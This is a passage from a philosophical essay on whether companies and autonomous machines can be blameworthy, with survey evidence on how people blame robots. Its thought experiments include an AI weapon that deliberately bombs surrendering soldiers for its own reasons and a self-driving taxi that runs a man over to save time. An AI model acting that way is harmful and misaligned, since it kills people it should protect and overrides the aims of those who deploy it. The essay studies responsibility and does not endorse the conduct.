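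Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver have tried to explain this control further. Hess argues that a group acts freely when its actions come from its own sources of action and from mechanisms that respond to reasons. Silver holds that it is enough for the group to be sensitive to its reasons and able to be motivated by them, whether or not it has a mind. The employees' company can meet this standard, because if new tests showed that the guard did not work, B and C would change their votes and the company would cancel its order.

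Pettit had proposed similar requirements in 2007, when he argued that corporations are morally responsible because they have autonomy, normative judgement and self-control. According to *Should corporations have the right to vote?*, both supporters and opponents of corporate moral agency seem to accept these requirements. The article argues that corporations that meet them should also have the right to vote in a liberal democracy. Most people would find this conclusion hard to accept. Defenders of corporate responsibility can reject it by arguing that people have the vote to protect their own interests, and that being open to blame does not give a company interests of that kind.

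The three conditions do not require an agent to feel anything. Collins thinks this omission is a mistake, although she also argues that a company can feel guilt through its employees.

### Can the members control the result by lying?

So far we have assumed that A, B and C vote for what they believe. Moen argues that without this assumption, we can explain the group's behaviour by what its members want.

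Suppose A knows the company will use the premise-based procedure. If she votes honestly, it will spend her pay rise on a guard she considers useless. But if she says the danger is not serious, only C will say that it is, so the company will reject the first premise by two votes to one and will not buy the guard. B can do the same by denying that the guard would work, and C by denying that the danger is serious. Each of them has the deciding vote on both premises he or she accepts.

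If A only wants to prevent the purchase, she can safely vote no on every premise without knowing how the others will vote, because voting no on a premise can never cause the company to buy the guard. If B and C think the same way, the company will reject all three premises. It will then believe that the danger is not serious, that the guard would not work and that the cost is unbearable, although most of its members disagree with each of these beliefs.

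Moen also argues that this makes the intentional stance less useful. We expect an agent's beliefs to follow the evidence fairly well. If the workers can all see a bare cable and the company still concludes there is no danger, we have to look at what its members want to understand why.

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen argues that honest voting does not remove the problem, because members who know the procedure also know that they could have voted differently. If A honestly says the danger is serious, knowing that this will help bring about the purchase, she must care more about the company's view of the danger than about the purchase. So the result still reflects her preferences. The person who sets the agenda also has power. A manager can get a no by asking only whether to buy the guard, or a yes by asking only about the premises.

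Moen takes the argument further in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, arguing that strategic voting can produce the outcome members prefer, whatever procedure the group uses. In the example, if the employees care only about the purchase, the company will reject it whether they vote on it directly or on the premises. This removes the difference in outcomes that seemed to show that the company had a mind of its own. List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically, but Moen thinks they underestimate how much this threatens their view.

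Moen applies the argument to blame in *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024). Some philosophers infer that if a group acts on attitudes that few or none of its members hold, the members cannot be fully responsible for what it does, so the group must be. Moen replies that the members are responsible for the group's behaviour because they control how it forms its attitudes.

He is clearly right about some cases. Suppose A lies about the danger, the company does not buy the guard, and a worker is electrocuted. A cannot excuse herself by pointing to the minutes. She may have thought the guard was useless, but she knew about the danger and prevented the company from acting on it. The company might have an excuse, just as a person might if a trusted adviser had lied to him.

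But this comparison also suggests an answer to Moen. A person who is manipulated into a false belief still holds that belief. When A alone lies, the minutes record that the danger is not serious, and the maintenance crew may leave the cable bare as a result. This entry functions as the company's belief even though A and C believe the opposite. A's lie explains how the company came to have the belief, but it does not show that the company has none. Moen could reply that we can describe all this by talking about A, the crew and a piece of paper. That is possible with three employees, but much harder when the record has passed through several departments and nobody remembers who voted for it.

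A defender can also question how much control each member has. Suppose the company has 300 employees, 100 of whom think like A, 100 like B and 100 like C. Every premise now wins by 200 votes to 100, so no employee acting alone can stop the purchase by lying. At least 51 of the 200 who accept a premise would have to vote against it, though they could organise themselves to do so.

In many companies, different people judge different premises. An engineer assesses the danger, a laboratory tests the guard, and the finance department decides what the company can afford. The engineer could still block the purchase by lying, but she may not know that her report will lead to a purchase. We can't infer from her honest report that she preferred that result.

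Some members may also care more about following the procedure than about any particular outcome. A judge can answer each legal question honestly and accept whatever ruling follows, without having wanted that ruling. Moen may say that this is still a preference, but it is a preference for letting the court's procedure decide, so we have to mention the procedure to explain the ruling. List and Pettit need only some groups whose members are honest often enough for us to explain the groups' behaviour in this way. We need evidence about actual organisations to find out how many such groups there are.

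Even if Moen is right that the members have control, the company may have control too. If A could have prevented an accident by telling the truth, and the company could have prevented it by having someone check her claim, we may have grounds to blame both. Philosophers who defend blaming companies also point to disasters, such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where blaming individuals seems to leave something out.

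## An autonomous weapon that commits a war crime: the argument that agency is not enough

The tabletop robot cannot judge whether its actions are wrong, and that is reason enough not to blame it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a machine that is much harder to excuse. An uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender.

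Sparrow stipulates that the machine made no mistake. It identified the soldiers correctly, its orders were clear, and it knew what the bombs would do. It also had a reason. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten the enemy troops who were watching, or was taking revenge for other robots destroyed in battle. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

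No such weapon existed in 2007. Cruise missiles and torpedoes could already find their own way to a target, but Sparrow thought they raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. He had in mind machines that act on their own "beliefs", "desires" and "values" and revise their beliefs as they learn. Such a machine passes the functionalist test for agency because it has states that play the roles of belief and desire. It also passes the interpretivist test, because an enemy officer who assumed that it wanted to avoid the burden of guarding prisoners could predict that it would bomb the next column too.

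### Who is responsible for the bombing?

Sparrow thinks we can't fairly blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers couldn't predict or control. He compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

Although the commanding officer seems a better candidate to hold responsible, Sparrow argues that the officer does not control the decision if the weapon really chooses its own targets. That differs from the case of a shell that lands off target, where we hold the officer who ordered it responsible, because a shell does not choose where to land. An army could avoid the problem by having a person approve every strike, but Sparrow expects armies to give this up, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam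 the link between the weapon and its operator.

That leaves the machine, and Sparrow thinks we can't hold it responsible either. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths. We owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and why it happened.

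He compares the weapon to a child soldier. An army that gives a ten-year-old boy a rifle does not control what he does with it, but the boy is too young to fully understand what it means to kill someone. The boy makes a choice, but it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it.

This comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow. We blame officers who send children into battle, partly because they have handed life-and-death decisions to someone who cannot be held responsible for them. An officer who launches a weapon he cannot control could deserve blame for the same reason. But he would deserve it for launching the weapon, and Sparrow could still be right that nobody deserves blame for the choice to bomb these particular men.

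### Collins's argument

Collins quotes Sparrow in support of an argument about what blame requires. It has four steps:

1. Complex machines pass the functionalist and interpretivist tests for agency.
2. Complex machines can also meet List and Pettit's three conditions. They can face a morally significant choice, judge their options and control which one they take.
3. Complex machines are not blameworthy.
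4. So passing the tests is not enough to make something blameworthy, even if it also meets the three conditions.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. By "machines" Collins means machines that existed in the early 2020s, when she was writing, and she sets aside significantly more sophisticated future machines. Sparrow's weapon is one of these future machines. He allowed that a machine could be responsible for what it did if its suffering moved us as human suffering does, though he believed that no machine would ever meet this condition. The weapon can therefore serve as an example in Collins's argument only if we suppose that it feels nothing, despite its intelligence.

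### Does the weapon understand that killing prisoners is wrong?

Someone who wants to blame companies but not machines is likely to attack the second premise. The weapon clearly faced a morally significant choice. It also seems to have had control, since in Sparrow's description its orders influence its actions but don't determine them. But we might doubt that it could judge its options, because it only processes data, whereas a board of directors can discuss whether a plan is wrong.

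Collins replies that nothing prevents a machine from making judgements about what should be done. People can teach it methods for reaching such judgements, it can teach itself others, and it has access to plenty of evidence. We may wonder whether it really understands any of this, but she thinks we can wonder the same about a company.

She illustrates the point with a thought experiment by Ned Block, in which every citizen of China does the job of one brain cell. Each phones certain people whenever certain others have phoned her, so that together they copy the signals in a human brain. Suppose they copy the brain of someone who is working out that it is wrong to kill prisoners. No citizen needs to know what the calls are about. Block doubted that such a system would have a mind, and he used it as an objection to functionalism. Functionalists have to say that the system understands whatever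 the brain understands, as long as the calls play the same role as the brain's signals.

A functionalist who thinks a company's understanding consists in how its committees and reports work together can't deny understanding to the weapon just because it is made of chips. Likewise, an interpretivist who credits a company with understanding because this makes sense of its behaviour must do the same for a machine when this makes equally good sense of the machine's behaviour.

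Two leading accounts of moral understanding also do not separate companies from machines. Collins reports Alison Hills's view that moral understanding involves giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral inferences. If we asked the weapon before its mission why it would be wrong to bomb soldiers who have surrendered, it might answer that they are no longer a threat, and infer that it would also be wrong to shoot at a pilot parachuting from a burning plane. Paulina Sliwa takes moral understanding to involve a high degree of moral knowledge, and the weapon might give the right answer in thousands of cases. Collins assumes that we can define explaining, inferring and knowing by what they do. If this is wrong, the weapon may not understand anything, but then it is hard to see how a company could.

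Unlike the Chinese citizens, who do not know what their calls are about, the members of a hospital's ethics committee know what they are discussing. List and Pettit rely on the members' understanding when they argue that a group can make moral judgements because its members can. They could say that a company gets its understanding from people, while the weapon has nobody inside it to get understanding from.

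This reply is a problem for functionalists, who cannot say that it matters whether a person or a circuit carries out a step in the reasoning. If it does matter, a company is open to blame partly because it is made of people, which is close to Collins's view that a company can feel guilt through its employees. The weapon too might get its moral judgements from people, if its makers trained it on thousands of cases that military lawyers had decided.

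The comparison does not prove that any machine understands right and wrong. We could also treat companies and machines alike by blaming neither. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argues that corporations are not blameworthy, although we may still punish them when they do wrong (reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*).

### Punishment and suffering

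To support her third premise, that complex machines are not blameworthy, Collins appeals to how people react to robots and also gives separate arguments about punishment, remorse and forgiveness.

Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fitting target of blame or praise, and consequently of punishment or reward. We can therefore hold the weapon responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. He considers docking its wages, if it earned any, locking it up, sending electric shocks through the sensors that detect damage, and destroying it. These measures might satisfy our desire for revenge, but he thinks they would be punishment only if the weapon suffered. A dead soldier's mother would not be satisfied to hear that the machine was "suffering" because it could no longer play chess online.

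Sparrow means the kind of suffering that would give us obligations to the weapon. Suppose the army punishes the weapon and then learns that another aircraft dropped the bomb. If the weapon had suffered in this way, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. Not everyone accepts it, and *Punishing Robots* presents punishing the machines as a solution to Sparrow's problem.

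Even if Sparrow is right about punishment, the weapon might still deserve blame. You can resent a friend for giving away your secret without thinking that anyone should punish her. Someone who believes that no one ever deserves to suffer can still be indignant at a liar. Sepinwall, conversely, would punish companies without blaming them. Collins therefore needs a reason to think that blame, and not only punishment, is inappropriate when its target cannot feel anything.

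### Blame and remorse

Collins draws on recent accounts of blame by Coleen Macnamara, David Shoemaker and Miranda Fricker. As she reads them, a crucial function of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse. When you tell your friend that she betrayed you, you want her to see what she did and feel bad about it. If she replies, "Noted, I'll keep your secrets in future," she has promised to reform, but you may well think she has missed the point. On these accounts, the weapon is the wrong kind of thing to blame, because it could at most promise to reform, without feeling remorse.

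It is less clear that remorse requires feeling. Suppose a machine had functional guilt, a state that affects its behaviour as guilt affects a person's, whether or not the machine feels anything. After the bombing it reports itself, apologises to the families, gives up other goals to make amends and never attacks prisoners again. If the purpose of blame is to get wrongdoers to recognise and repair what they have done, blaming the machine would have succeeded.

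Collins therefore has to claim that blame is meant to elicit the feeling itself. The friend's cool reply gives this claim some support, because we want more from her than better behaviour. But we may want more because a human being who answers like that usually does not care and will do it again. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how we should react to someone whose words and actions reliably showed care but who felt nothing.

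### Forgiveness

Collins takes her argument about forgiveness from Shoemaker's *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019). As she reports it, something is "blameable" only if we could forgive it, and we can forgive only something capable of sincere, felt remorse. Your friend's remorse may finally allow you to stop resenting her. Even if the weapon printed an apology, it would feel no remorse for the families to respond to.

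Shoemaker's own conclusion, which is about companies, is more complicated. He finds a paradox in how we respond to them. They have the features needed to produce blameworthy actions, but they lack the capacities for being "angrily blamed". He argues that we can dissolve the paradox if we recognise several kinds of responsibility, but not if we think there is only one. So for Shoemaker, something may have acted in a blameworthy way even if it is not a proper target of angry blame. If the same is true of the weapon, its decision to bomb the prisoners might be blameworthy even though it makes no sense to be angry with it.

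Collins can still use Shoemaker's argument because, in her sense of the word, something is blameworthy only if anger or resentment towards it is apt. What Shoemaker calls unblamable is therefore roughly what she calls not blameworthy. But he applies the argument to companies, and she can't accept that application without giving up her view that companies can deserve blame. Anyone who uses "blameworthy" as Shoemaker does can accept what he says about forgiveness but still reject Collins's premise about machines.

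The argument may also be circular. To forgive someone is to give up resentment that was apt, which is why we can't forgive a landslide. If we can't forgive the weapon because resenting it was never apt, we have already assumed that the weapon is not blameworthy, and we can't use forgiveness to prove it. Collins could avoid the circle by starting from the weapon's inability to feel remorse, but then she would need to show that remorse matters to blame, which the previous argument was meant to do. She acknowledges how much depends on this and says she follows these authors in assuming that the capacity to feel remorse is important for blameworthiness.

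### Moral self-awareness

In *I, VOLKSWAGEN*, Collins thinks robots lack moral self-awareness, which she defines as a felt, belief-like grasp of the thought "I have done wrong", "I am doing wrong" or "I will do wrong". She distinguishes three parts of this state, and we can see what each adds by imagining a human pilot in the weapon's place.

The pilot must think of the bombing as wrong. Being upset only because he will lose a promotion is not enough. He must also recognise that he is the one who did it. If he reads a report condemning whoever flew the third aircraft and does not realise that it was his, he may be outraged, but he is not aware of having done wrong himself. Finally, he must feel that he did wrong. He could sign a confession and believe every word, as he believes what his medical records say about his blood group, and still not feel it.

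Collins describes moral self-awareness as the felt part of emotions such as remorse, guilt and regret. The weapon could store a record that it had done wrong and use it to correct its later behaviour. The record and the correction might give it something like two other parts of these emotions, but it would still not feel anything.

To be blameworthy, an agent needs only the capacity for moral self-awareness. Suppose the pilot bombs the prisoners and never thinks of them again. If blame required him to feel remorse, he would escape it by being indifferent, even though his indifference is part of what we resent. On Collins's view he is blameworthy because he could feel that he did wrong, just as a French speaker keeps the ability to speak French while she is asleep. Psychopaths are a harder case, because they may lack the capacity.

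### Is feeling what the weapon lacks?

Even if all of Collins's premises are true, they show only that passing the tests and meeting the three conditions is not enough for blameworthiness. They do not show what else is required. Adding the capacity for moral self-awareness to List and Pettit's conditions implies that machines are not blameworthy, but so would adding any other condition that every machine fails, such as having been born.

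The pilot differs from the weapon in many ways besides having feelings. For example, he grew up among people who taught him right from wrong, and nobody designed him to want what he wants. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, mention personhood, autonomy, consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons and the capacity for emotion as possible requirements for moral agency, and report no consensus. Even philosophers who require consciousness may not require a capacity for guilt. On one version that Semler (2025) describes, agents must be aware of their actions as they deliberate and have conscious control over them, whatever they are able to feel afterwards.

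Collins has to rely on her arguments about punishment, remorse and forgiveness to show that feeling is the missing condition. The argument about remorse matters most, because the one about punishment does not extend to blame and the one about forgiveness seems to depend on remorse.

### What would blaming the weapon achieve?

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blame does much more than produce remorse. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They do not think blame could give a machine what it deserves, because it is hard to see how blame could harm a machine. They also reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer.

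Blame could, however, change what a machine does. Its programmers could adjust its priorities in response to complaints, or it could learn from a large collection of them. Altehenger and Menges think a machine might even respond better than a person, because once it had learned from blame it would not give in to temptation, and if it were well programmed it would not try to shift the blame to somebody else.

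Other benefits of blame do not require the machine to respond or to understand. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, pedestrians can stand up for themselves, show other people what they value, and start a conversation about how such cars should behave. We condemn long-dead slaveholders and Nazis for some of the same reasons. In Sparrow's case, the families could protest that the soldiers did not deserve to die, and other people could show them support by joining in.

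Blame can also help us manage our relationships, an idea that Altehenger and Menges take from T. M. Scanlon. Suppose a machine that plans the work of a household's staff starts searching the internet for bargains instead, so its owners stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges compare this to giving less money to Greenpeace after one of its activists parachuted into a football stadium and injured two spectators. But a donor may also resent Greenpeace. The owners' response looks more like Strawson's objective attitude, and they might treat an unreliable dishwasher the same way.

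Altehenger and Menges accept that none of this shows that a machine is blameworthy. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare blaming something that is not blameworthy to being amused by a joke that isn't funny. Such blame is unfitting, even if it is justified overall.

Altehenger and Menges think this lack of fit may matter less with machines. One main objection to blaming the innocent is that it is unfair to them, and this does not seem to apply if blame cannot harm its target. They accept that blaming a weapon could distract us from the people who built or launched it, and that this may sometimes be a good reason not to blame the weapon. But in some cases there may be no one else to blame, or the person who deserves blame may be out of reach when a victim needs support.

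The distinction between useful and fitting blame also creates a difficulty for Collins. If the good effects of blaming a machine can't show that it is blameworthy, it is unclear why our failure to make it feel remorse should show that it is not. Both arguments seem to appeal to the effects of blame.

Her best answer would be that when we blame someone, we demand remorse, and don't merely tend to cause it. If I ask a statue the way to the station, I may do some good by amusing the people around me, but I am still asking for an answer that a statue can't give. Similarly, if resenting someone involves demanding remorse, we are wrong to resent the weapon, however much our protest comforts the families. If we are demanding only that the wrongdoer recognise the wrong, make amends and act differently, a machine that feels nothing might be able to do what we ask.

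### A taxi that runs over a man

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further and argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy, in one sense of the word. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching. He can't get round the man, and turning back would take time, so he runs him over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and does the same thing for the same reason. If Travis is blameworthy because he doesn't care about the man, they ask, why isn't Tesber?

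The argument uses an account by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which an agent is blameworthy if it acted as it did because it wanted something bad for its own sake, or because it did not want something good for its own sake. Tesber does not want to avoid killing people, and it would have stopped if it had wanted to avoid this strongly enough.

Altehenger and colleagues, following Arpaly and Schroeder, hold that an absence explains what happens only if the missing thing could easily have been present. Crops can fail because the rain did not come, but not because aliens did not bring eternal life to the Earth. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill. A toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so its absence does not explain what he does, and the account does not imply that he is blameworthy.

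This way of excluding toddlers has an odd result. Imagine two taxis that are equally indifferent to the man in the road. A programmer could have given the first a concern for human life by changing a setting, but the second has a simpler design that leaves no room for it. Only the first would be blameworthy, although the difference seems to concern what the taxis' makers could have done. Altehenger and colleagues could reply that it would not be so bad if toddlers turned out to be blameworthy too, since their paper uses the word in a limited sense. To blame Tesber in this sense is to judge it ruthless and disapprove of what it did. It does not involve resentment or indignation, or imply that Tesber deserves punishment.

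Collins can accept that Tesber is blameworthy in this sense, because she is asking whether resenting it would be apt. But the example is awkward for anyone who agrees with Strawson that we resent people for their ill will or indifference towards us. If Tesber is as indifferent to the man as Travis is, we need to explain why the man should resent only Travis. Collins's explanation is that Travis can feel that he has done wrong.

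## Survey experiments: do people blame robots and companies?

Collins's premise that machines are not blameworthy is appealing partly because of how people seem to react to machines. Sparrow also appealed to our reactions when he wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. Psychologists and philosophers have tested such claims by surveying several thousand people, and many of the answers do not fit these claims.

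### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 Americans recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in only half the versions. The story ended either with a dry season that left the water so polluted that many people fell ill, or with rain that diluted the fertiliser so that nobody did. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("a lot of blame").

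People thought the action about equally wrong whether a person, a company or a robot did it. The kind of agent made a small difference to blame, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 22 per cent. People blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions, but when it knew what it was doing, its average blame rating was still above the middle of the scale. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that people would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least.

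People blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once real harm has occurred, people look for a human who can answer for it and stop treating the robot as the culprit. If they are right, Collins's premise may describe fairly well how people think after serious harm. But the drop in blame was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it did not. Each of the twelve versions of the story had only about 43 readers. The results show more clearly that, in the harmful versions, people blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company.

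Participants could rate only the robot, Jarvis. Someone who blamed the farming company for putting a robot in charge of its fields could not record this, and may have given the robot a high rating instead. As Stuart and Kneer acknowledged in their draft, participants may also have imagined a robot far more advanced than any that existed. Collins makes no claim about such machines, so blaming an imaginary one would not count against her view.

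Other experiments have had mixed results. Stuart and Kneer report that in work by Bertram Malle and colleagues, some 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. In a scenario where a runaway trolley was about to kill several people, participants blamed a robot more than a human for not diverting the trolley towards one person. But when Daniel Shank and colleagues used stories based on real events, such as a Twitter bot that posted hate speech, people usually considered the AI system less at fault than a human.

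### Sparrow's bombing as an experiment

Kneer and Christen (2023; journal version 2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example on 307 people, 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot commits the war crime that Sparrow described. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

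Participants held EMEX2 much less responsible than Woods. The gap was 0.89 standard deviations overall and widest in Germany. Even so, the average rating for EMEX2 was above the scale's midpoint in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. If nearly everyone found the idea of a morally responsible machine absurd, these averages should have been near the bottom of the scale.

The general, however, received higher ratings when he had sent the machine. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human pair and the pair that included a machine. People seem to have moved some responsibility from the pilot to the general without thinking any had disappeared. Sparrow's argument may still be sound, but most of these participants would not have accepted its conclusion.

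Collins could use the gap between EMEX2 and Woods to defend a weaker premise, that we hold machines *less* blameworthy than people. She would still have to explain the difference, but the feature that explains it might come in degrees. For instance, EMEX2 might have seemed to understand less or to be less free than Woods, rather than simply to lack feeling.

### Wanting to punish a machine

Punishment gives us another way to find out what people think. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, recruited 3,315 Americans and gave each of them a case from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human had done harm. In some cases a human was supervising, and in others the agent was completely autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it had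 done. These were the average ratings on a four-point scale, with 0 the lowest:

| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the makeup of the population, supported these findings.

Participants disagreed widely about how much to punish machines. Their ratings averaged 1.42, with a standard deviation of 1.28. If the possible answers were 0, 1, 2 and 3, about 70 per cent of participants must have chosen 0 or 3 to produce those figures. Roughly a third must have wanted no punishment at all, and roughly a third the most they could choose. So it is misleading to say that people want to punish machines moderately, or to claim either that "we" punish machines or that "we" do not. Many people agree with philosophers who find the idea of punishing a robot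 absurd, though probably not a majority.

Lima and colleagues also asked what punishing a machine would achieve. Participants tended to deny that it would serve as retribution or deter the machine from future offences. They were more inclined to think that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay compensation. Many people therefore wanted to punish machines even though they doubted that punishment would work.

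One explanation is that people want to punish someone for a serious harm and will accept the machine as the target. John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody deserves punishment. *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a 2025 discussion of the public desire to punish AI, suggests that punishing the developers or users may not give people the satisfaction they would get from punishing the AI itself. If this is right, the urge to punish AI is better evidence of what victims need than of whether the AI deserves punishment.

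### Does a blame rating express resentment?

Participants' ratings are relevant to Collins's premise only if "blame" meant more to them than causing harm. The Jarvis experiment gives us a good reason to think it did. One robot knew about the pollution and the other didn't, but both spread the same fertiliser with the same results, so they were equally the cause of any harm. People put much more blame on the robot that knew. Kneer and Christen asked separately about causal and moral responsibility and found that the average ratings differed.

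The blame ratings don't show that anybody resented the robot. A participant who thinks of blame as a mark in a moral ledger could give Jarvis a 6 without feeling anything. To find out whether people resent machines, researchers would have to ask them about resentment or observe how they treat a machine that has wronged them.

The wish to punish is closer to resentment, but we also "punish" a dog to train it. If participants in Lima's survey wanted to punish machines in order to train them, those who thought machines could learn from their mistakes should have wanted to punish them more, but the correlation was practically zero. People who expected punishment to serve as retribution did want more of it, and so did those who expected it to deter. This looks more like a desire to give the machine what it deserves than to repair it, at least among those who thought it could deserve anything.

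*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found, according to its subtitle, that humans judge all AIs for the actions of one. This suggests that lower opinions of AI in general might reflect caution about a type of product rather than resentment. If your neighbour's dishwasher catches fire, you may stop trusting dishwashers of that make, whereas if your neighbour insults you, you resent him and not everyone on the street. The finding is not decisive, though, because people also hold grudges against whole groups of human beings.

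### Companies that think but do not feel

Experiments on companies bring in the capacity to feel, which Collins cares about. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about consciousness*, argued that people treat states that involve feeling differently from other mental states. Participants would say that a company had intentions, beliefs and even certain emotions, as long as the description didn't use the word "feel". For example, it would be fine to say that a company regrets a decision, but not that it feels regret. Knobe and Prinz thought that people judge whether something has beliefs by how it functions, but also consider what it is physically made of when they judge whether it can feel.

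If people really think this way, they already separate agency from feeling much as Collins does. Knobe reported in Scientific American that people gave exactly the same pattern of answers about God as about Google, although God, unlike Google, is not made up of employees. Perhaps people deny feelings to both because neither has a body. Robots have bodies, but people who said that a simple robot could not feel pain tended to explain that it was metal and not biological.

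Later experiments with more rigorous designs did not replicate the contrast. The original study also contained one exception to it, since participants gave surprisingly high ratings to a company's "experiencing a sudden urge". Sytsma and Machery object to comparing companies with people, because the two differ in how they work and what they do, as well as in whether they can feel. People might refuse to say that a company feels upset because it cannot cry or lose its appetite. To show that people have a separate concept of feeling, an experimenter would have to describe two things that function and behave alike and find that people ascribe different mental states to them.

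The objection matters here because people who have no separate concept of feeling cannot be relying on one when they decline to blame a machine. Their reaction might be common, and even correct, without supporting Collins's explanation of it.

Researchers who avoid the subtle wording of Knobe and Prinz still find that people think companies have little ability to feel. Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan found that people rated a company about as person-like as an ant, according to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*. Klement reports 800 participants in *Corporations are ants not people*. People see some companies as more human than others, and trust them differently as a result.

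Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, ran four experiments in which participants regarded companies as able to have intentions but unable to feel pain. Participants got angry at companies that did wrong but did not sympathize with companies that were wronged. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?* reports that this lack of sympathy was partly because people saw companies as less able to suffer than individuals. Senior executives and participants who read about Google in humanlike terms thought companies had more capacity to feel.

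Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015) describes an experiment by Mark Plitt and colleagues that had a similar result. Some of the 40 subjects read about a person or a company doing something good, neutral or bad, such as giving money to charity, buying a printer or breaking the law. A company's bad acts drew slightly more negative emotion than the same acts by a person, and its good acts drew less positive emotion. The sample was small, but the results give no sign that people judge companies more leniently because companies cannot feel.

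People also show this anger outside surveys. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, drivers avoided BP petrol stations. Shoemaker points out that BP had sold the stations years before, so the drivers mainly hurt small-business owners. He adds that people struggled to find another proper target, and the anger soon faded. The drivers may have been wrong about who owned the stations, but Shoemaker thinks the deeper problem was that a company is the wrong kind of thing to be angry with. How angry people were can't tell us whether a company is a proper target.

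### Does ascribed feeling predict blame?

The experiments offer little support for the idea that ordinary people blame only things they think can feel. If they did, Collins could say that her condition was already part of how we blame, even if some people applied it to robots by mistake. But Rai and Diermeier's participants were angry with companies that they considered unable to feel pain. Their beliefs about what companies could feel helped to explain how much sympathy they had, which is different from blame.

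The best evidence on blame for machines links it to the mental states people attribute to them. Among the 181 people who read about the robot Jarvis, those who agreed more strongly that it knew about the pollution tended to blame it more (correlation 0.57), as did those who agreed more strongly that it wanted to pollute the water (0.47). A companion study, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), used another story about a fertiliser that might poison people. Participants attributed more mental states to an AI system, and blamed it more, when they thought it was more sophisticated.

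These studies did not measure whether participants thought the machine could feel, so they cannot rule out that feeling matters too. Someone who thinks that Jarvis knows and wants things may also suspect that it has feelings. The story stated whether Jarvis knew, so the correlation between knowledge and blame partly reflects that people who read about a robot that knew blamed it more than people who read about one that didn't.

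Lima and colleagues did measure perceived awareness, which sounds closer to feeling. Their participants considered machines only slightly aware of their actions, and many wanted to punish them anyway. But being aware of an action can simply mean knowing what one is doing, which is much less than being able to feel guilty about it.

Feeling may matter more to what happens after we blame someone than to the blame itself. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* starts from the idea that people want wrongdoers to suffer, and are left dissatisfied by companies because companies seem unable to. It reports that a CEO can make an organisation seem more capable of feeling, and that people then find punishing it more satisfying and its apologies more effective. This fits what Collins and Shoemaker say about remorse and forgiveness. A customer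 may be angry with a bank without wondering whether it can feel anything, but when the bank apologises, she wants to know whether anyone there is sorry. Collins would say that she was already demanding remorse when she got angry. Someone else could say that she was right to be angry either way, and that remorse only affects when she should stop.

A fairer test of Collins's condition would apply Sytsma and Machery's advice to blame. Participants would read about two machines that do wrong and then reason, speak and act identically, but one feels guilty and the other feels nothing. They would then say how much they resented each. If they resented both equally, it would be hard to claim that ordinary blame presupposes the capacity to feel guilt.

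### What surveys can do to a philosophical premise

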